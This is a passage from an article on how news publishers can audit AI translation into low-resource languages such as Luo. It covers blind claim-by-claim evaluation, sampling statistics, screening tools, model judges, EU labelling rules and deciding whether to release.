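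The first step of an audit could have caught this. With a list of disputed names and the form NHK wanted in each language, software could have checked every subtitle for the wrong form without taking an evaluator's time. A random sample would probably have missed the problem. If one story in 500 mentions the islands, a sample of 50 stories has less than a 10% chance of including one. The auditor should therefore add a second sample of stories about borders, elections and ethnic conflict, and report its results separately because they don't show how often errors occur in ordinary news.

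NHK also had an employee who could read Chinese and happened to be watching. The service ran in Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian too (ABU, *NHK WORLD-JAPAN introduces Ukrainian subtitles*, 2022), where an equally damaging error might have gone unnoticed for longer.

### The sample and the claims

The Luo site runs its system for four weeks without publishing anything, which produces 1,120 translations. Software then picks 50 at random. Refusals and half-finished translations stay in the pool, since leaving them out would make the system look better than it is. The auditor keeps the unedited output and records the model version, the prompt and the settings.

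A staff member who reads English fills in the claim record for each article with four hedged claims, chosen at random if the article has more, for a total of 200. The record also includes two unhedged claims from each article to catch hedges added in translation. The auditor reports the results for these unhedged claims separately.

None of this work requires knowledge of Luo, though someone fluent in Luo would have to do it if the translation ran in the opposite direction. Newsrooms may eventually have part of the record ready before an audit starts. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* describes the "News Atom", a framework by Sannuta Raghu of the Indian news site Scroll. The framework labels each sentence of journalism with its provenance, attribution and editorial context. IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, is exploring whether the framework could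 become a data standard.

### Judging the claims blind

The evaluators receive the Luo translation and a list of bare propositions, such as "The outbreak started at the river port". The list leaves out hedges and sources. For each proposition, they answer two questions about the Luo text:

- Does the article present this as a fact, as likely, as possible or as doubtful, or does it not mention it?
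- Who vouches for it?

They also write down anything in the translation that no proposition on the list covers, so that the auditor can identify additions. The list therefore has to cover the whole article, including the claims that nobody will count. The auditor then compares the answers with the claim record.

Evaluators don't see the English, so they can't read its hedges into the Luo, and the site can recruit people who would not qualify as translators. A professional translated ten of the 50 articles, and a bilingual journalist planted 20 changes in those translations to how certain a claim is or who it comes from. The evaluators know that some translations are human and some contain planted errors, but not which ones.

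Suppose both evaluators find the same change in 10 of the 200 hedged claims, and only one of them finds a change in another 13. A bilingual editor who sees both texts and both answers, without the evaluators' names, confirms five of the 13. The total is then 15 changed claims, or 7.5%. The auditor should also publish the other counts, because they show how much the result depends on judgment. Counting only unanimous findings would give 5%, and counting every finding would give 11.5%.

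The planted changes help to estimate how many real changes both evaluators missed. If the evaluators catch 17 of the 20 planted changes, or 85%, and find 12 strengthened claims in the real translations, the actual number is probably about 14. This assumes planted changes are as hard to spot as real ones, and they may be easier.

### What 15 changed claims can show

Of the 200 hedged claims, 12 became stronger in Luo and 3 became weaker. The strengthening rate is therefore 6%, but another 50 articles would have given a somewhat different figure. Wilson's method gives a range that works well for small rates. With *p* as the observed share, *n* as the number of claims and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

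range = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 12 out of 200, the range runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%.

A sign test shows whether the system leans in one direction. If strengthening and weakening were equally likely, each change would be like a coin toss. Fifteen tosses can come out in 32,768 ways, of which 455 have exactly 12 heads, 105 have 13, 15 have 14 and one has 15. Doubling the sum covers equally uneven results in the other direction:

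2 × (455 + 105 + 15 + 1) / 32,768 ≈ 0.035

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time, which is moderate evidence that the system makes claims firmer.

Both calculations assume that the claims are independent, but claims from one article are not. They share a reporter, a subject and often the same hedge. If the model has no good Luo equivalent for "reportedly", a court report that uses the word six times will produce six errors with a single cause. The model's input also includes the sentences it has already translated, so one early choice can determine later ones.

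Statisticians allow for this by calculating how many independent claims the sample is worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *m* is the number of claims per article, and *r* measures how alike the results within an article are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different articles) to 1 (identical). The table assumes that *r* is 0.2 and that 6% of claims became stronger.

| 200 claims drawn from | Effective number | 95% range |
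|---|---|---|
| 200 articles, one claim each | 200 | 3.5% to 10.2% |
| 50 articles, four claims each | 125 | 3.0% to 11.6% |
| 10 articles, 20 claims each | 42 | 1.9% to 17.6% |

Using ten long articles would save the evaluators some reading but provide much less evidence about the service. It would also weaken the sign test. Suppose that the 12 strengthened claims came from seven articles and the three weakened ones from three others. Counting articles instead of claims gives a split of seven to three, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 34% of the time. A publisher that reported only the p-value of 0.035 from counting claims would overstate its evidence.

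A system may still distort about 1% of claims even if a sample of 300 independent claims contains no distortions. At that rate, the chance of a clean sample is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of claims is a shortcut for estimating this upper limit on the true rate. On a site that publishes 400 claims a day, a 1% rate means about four distorted claims a day. If the 300 claims came from 30 articles with ten claims each, and *r* is again 0.2, the sample is equivalent to only about 107 independent claims and the limit rises to 2.8%.

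### Errors that the screening tool did not flag

Publishers with few evaluators can use software to decide what people should read first. A similar system already runs at VG, Norway's largest newspaper, where one AI model suggests headlines and search terms for about 200 articles a day and a second model checks them. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, reports that in October the second model rejected about one in six attempts across the newsrooms using the system. (VG's owner helps fund the research centre that Trattner directs.) Journalists at VG still check what passes, but a translation service with three Luo readers may be tempted to have them read only what the software rejects.

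Suppose that 1,000 translations include 50 with a serious error. A screening tool flags 150 translations, and 30 of those really do contain one.

| | Serious error | No serious error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 830 | 850 |

If evaluators read only the flagged translations, they correct 30 errors, and the other 20 reach readers without anyone at the site knowing. Automatic raters tend to favour fluent text, so those 20 may include some of the most misleading translations.

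The only way to find out is to read some of the 850 translations. Suppose the evaluators read 200 of these, chosen at random, and find five serious errors. Scaling up gives 850 × 5/200, or about 21 errors in the whole group. The 95% range is about 9 to 49, so the tool catches between 38% and 77% of all serious errors. A smaller sample would take less time to read, but with 100 translations there is about an 8% chance of finding no errors, and the site might then conclude that the tool misses nothing.

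The site should also calculate a separate error rate for each of the two groups. A single rate for everything the evaluators read would be too high, because they read every flagged translation but fewer than a quarter of the rest.

### Finding and paying evaluators

Radio stations are a good place to find evaluators. Two Nigerian members of the working group behind the CNTI review say their country's broadcasters use more than 20 Indigenous languages. Journalists who read the news in these languages already turn written English into careful spoken reports, and they know which hedges their audience will understand. In Paraguay, the outlet El Surti is building a Guaraní dataset and AI tools with the language community, which suggests that readers may also be willing to help.

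Volunteers and readers are often excellent at judging whether a text sounds natural and which variety of the language it uses. They have less practice noticing a change of source, so the two fixed questions suit them better than a quality score. A short trial with planted errors shows who can do the work.

Global Voices (2025), a site that relies on contributors and translators around the world, cites the low pay and poor conditions of people who work behind AI systems as one reason it limits AI use. Low pay also harms the audit. Paying evaluators a fixed sum per article encourages them to hurry, and paying them a bonus per error encourages them to find errors that aren't there. An hourly rate avoids both problems. The site should pay for the second judgment of each claim as well as the first, even when the two agree, because the agreement is part of the result.

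Some evaluators have an interest in the outcome. A freelance translator may lose work if the system passes, while the editor who bought the system may want it to pass. The blind procedure reduces this problem, though a good translator can often guess which texts came from a machine.

Trattner's account also helps to explain who can check a text most quickly. At the regional newspaper Bergens Tidende, AI writes a short version of each finished story. The newspaper's development editor estimates that the reporter needs between a few seconds and two minutes to check it and the editor another minute or two, while writing it by hand takes three to five minutes. These are one editor's guesses about summaries in Norwegian, but they have a convincing explanation, which is that the reporter already knows what the story says.

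The person who knows a story usually can't read its translation, so a reporter who also reads Luo is ideal for reviewing it before publication. But that reporter is a poor choice for the audit, because someone who remembers that a minister was only guessing may see a guess in the Luo text even if it isn't there.

### Back-translation and model judges

A reporter who reads no Luo can have a different model translate the Luo text back into English, then compare the result with the original. This can reveal a wrong weekday, a missing paragraph or an invented sentence within a minute or two. A Luo reader then checks whether the mistake is in the Luo text or came from the back-translation.

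A clean back-translation is much weaker evidence. Translating back into English can restore hedges that the Luo version lost, and it can turn stilted Luo, or Luo mixed with Swahili, into smooth English. The auditor should therefore keep articles that pass this check in the sampling pool.

A language model can also act as a judge and answer the two questions for every claim, which takes almost no human time. Its answers need calibration against human ones. In four weeks, the site's articles contain about 4,480 hedged claims, and the model judges them all, including the 200 that people judged. The corrected rate is:

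corrected rate = model's rate on all claims + (human rate − model's rate on the sample)

Suppose the model finds strengthening in 9% of all claims and in 10% of the sample, while people find it in 6% of the same sample. The model overstated the rate by four percentage points on the sample, so the best estimate for all claims is 9 − 4, or 5%.

Whether this makes the estimate more precise depends on how often the model and the evaluators disagree about individual claims. The table compares two possible judges, again with 12 strengthened claims among the 200. The margins do not account for the clustering of claims within articles.

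| Method | Found by the model | False alarms | Disagreements | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | – | – | – | ±3.3 points |
| Weak model judge | 9 of 12 | 11 | 14 | ±3.6 points |
| Strong model judge | 11 of 12 | 3 | 4 | ±2.0 points |

The weak judge catches three-quarters of the errors and judges 93% of the claims correctly, but it still makes the estimate slightly worse. As a rough rule, a model judge helps only if it disagrees with people on fewer claims than there are errors in the sample. That is hard to achieve when errors are rare, and a model that struggles with Luo may not manage it. The strong judge would help a lot, because without it people would have to judge about 540 claims to reach the same precision.

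The correction applies only to the language, translation system and judge version used to calculate it, so the French figures can't be used for Luo.

### Labels, review and the original text

Publishers' rules for AI translation range from a ban to full automation. Global Voices does not accept automatically generated translations, though its translators may look up words in an online tool. It argues that language models are not built to be factual, and that they favour the most common ways of writing online, which works against the less-heard voices it wants to publish. It admits that no tool can reliably detect AI translations, so it trusts its contributors to follow the rule.

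Coda Story's *Our policies* allows staff to start from a machine translation but requires a fluent speaker to review anything that appears in published work. Nikkei Asia (2026) offers subscribers automatic translations of its headlines and articles into seven languages, including Hindi and Tagalog, and presents them as a help with difficult English. New Eastern Europe's *Editorial Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) group translation with transcription as "assistive AI", which they define as supporting editors without creating original content, although AI translation tools sometimes invent content.

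Human review is the most common safeguard. In a November 2025 review of 55 studies and articles, CNTI concludes that it is still necessary, especially for text the public will read, and that the most promising workflows make reviewing easy. Laura Zelenko, who heads editorial standards at Bloomberg News, writes in the Columbia Journalism Review that nothing there goes out without human oversight, and that journalists should clearly label significant uses of AI. But CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* finds that such policies are poorly equipped to handle subtle biases in tools from outside companies. Regularly translating "may" as "is" would be one such bias, since each case looks like an ordinary wording choice.

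Since 2 August 2026, publishers in the European Union have had to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless it has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with lower limits for small companies. The European Commission's guidelines (2026) define human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge, including at least a check of the facts. Spell-checking, automated review and approval without real engagement do not count. The Commission lists a human-reviewed translation of a human-written article among its examples of text that needs no label.

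This test is stricter than it may seem for low-resource languages. A newsroom where nobody reads Northern Sámi can hardly examine the substance of a Northern Sámi text, whatever score an automatic rater gives it. Approving the original is probably not enough either, because the Commission treats text that AI reformulates after an editor's approval as AI-generated. An audit of 50 articles would not exempt the articles outside the sample.

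Veronika Macurova Krizova, who is responsible for AI policy at Czech Television and helped develop the EU's code of practice on labelling, doubts that the exception will work well. She told the Reuters Institute that skipping the checks is very easy. The same article cites experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave with 1,372 participants, who adopted AI answers even when the researchers had deliberately made them wrong. Reviewers also get tired, and Scroll has limited how much AI-assisted output its staff have to review.

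Labels are easy to add, but they give readers little help in judging a translation. NHK's subtitles carried a notice that the translation was automatic and might be incomplete, and NHK still decided that it could not vouch for the result. The Luo system strengthened 6% of hedged claims, and readers could not tell from a label which ones.

A link to the original is more useful, especially in Kenya, where many Luo speakers also read English. Few readers will compare the two texts, but when one of them reports an error, everyone can benefit. The site should invite such reports and answer them, but the number of reports doesn't measure the error rate, because readers rarely complain about mistranslations that read fluently.

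### Deciding whether to release

No study has established how accurate a news translation has to be. CNTI calls this a value judgment, which studies can inform but not settle. The publisher should decide what error rate is acceptable before seeing the results, because a publisher that has already announced a launch date may accept a rate, such as 6%, that it would otherwise have rejected.

The Luo site might decide to publish without individual review only if the upper end of the range for strengthened claims is below 5% and the sample contains no confirmed critical error, such as attributing an accusation to a named person who did not make it. Using the upper end requires evidence that the error rate is low, so a small sample can't pass simply because it is small.

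The system fails because, with four claims from each of 50 articles, the upper end of the interval is 11.6%. It would have fallen below 5% only if the system had strengthened two or fewer claims. At a rate of 6%, readers would see nearly ten hedged claims a day stated more firmly than the reporter wrote them.

The site can still offer news in Luo. If a bilingual editor needs ten minutes to review a translation, reviewing all 40 articles would take almost seven hours a day, but reviewing the 15 most important would take two and a half. Luo readers may be better served by those 15 reliable articles than by 40 doubtful ones. The site should decide how many articles to translate based on how many hours its reviewers have, not on how many the model can produce.

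The site could also publish some topics automatically, but the evidence for doing so has to come from a new sample. The ten sports reports in the audit contained only 40 hedged claims, so even if none were strengthened in translation, the true rate could be as high as 7.5%, or higher if the claims weren't independent. The site would also be choosing sport because it did well in the audit, so some of that success is probably luck.

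The site could also look for patterns in the errors. If nine of the 12 strengthened claims involved "reportedly", the editor can add an approved Luo equivalent to the prompt. The site then has to audit the new version on different articles, because the editor used the old ones to revise the prompt.

### After the model changes

An audit's results apply only to the version of the system tested, because a new model, a longer prompt or a different setting can correct some claims and introduce errors in others. The most efficient way to compare two versions is to translate the same articles with both and check only the claims where they differ.

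Suppose the new version repairs 10 of the 15 claims that the old one distorted, but distorts three that the old one had right. The number of distorted claims falls from 15 to 8, but a sign test on the 13 claims where the versions differ gives a p-value of 0.09, so a difference this large could still be due to chance. The site can add articles until the answer is clearer, or accept the new version as probably better and keep the human review.

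Some vendors change their models without telling customers, so the contract should require notice of changes and name the tests the vendor will run. The Reuters Institute reports that Factchequeado, a fact-checking organisation for Spanish speakers in the United States, negotiated regular automated testing with the company that built its chatbot and also runs its own evaluation every two weeks. The Luo site could run a private set of paired test sentences through the system every week and start a new audit when the results change more than they usually do between runs.

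Software can also detect gradual changes in the published text. James Fletcher, who leads responsible AI at the BBC, told the Reuters Institute that some translation biases are visible only in bulk. An auditor can't tell from one text whether a system favors male pronouns, but can from 10,000. The site can similarly track the percentage of English sentences with "reportedly" whose Luo translation contains an approved hedge. This percentage doesn't measure faithfulness, because it excludes correct translations that use other words. But if it falls from 80% to 60% in one week, a Luo reader should check that week's articles before the next scheduled audit.
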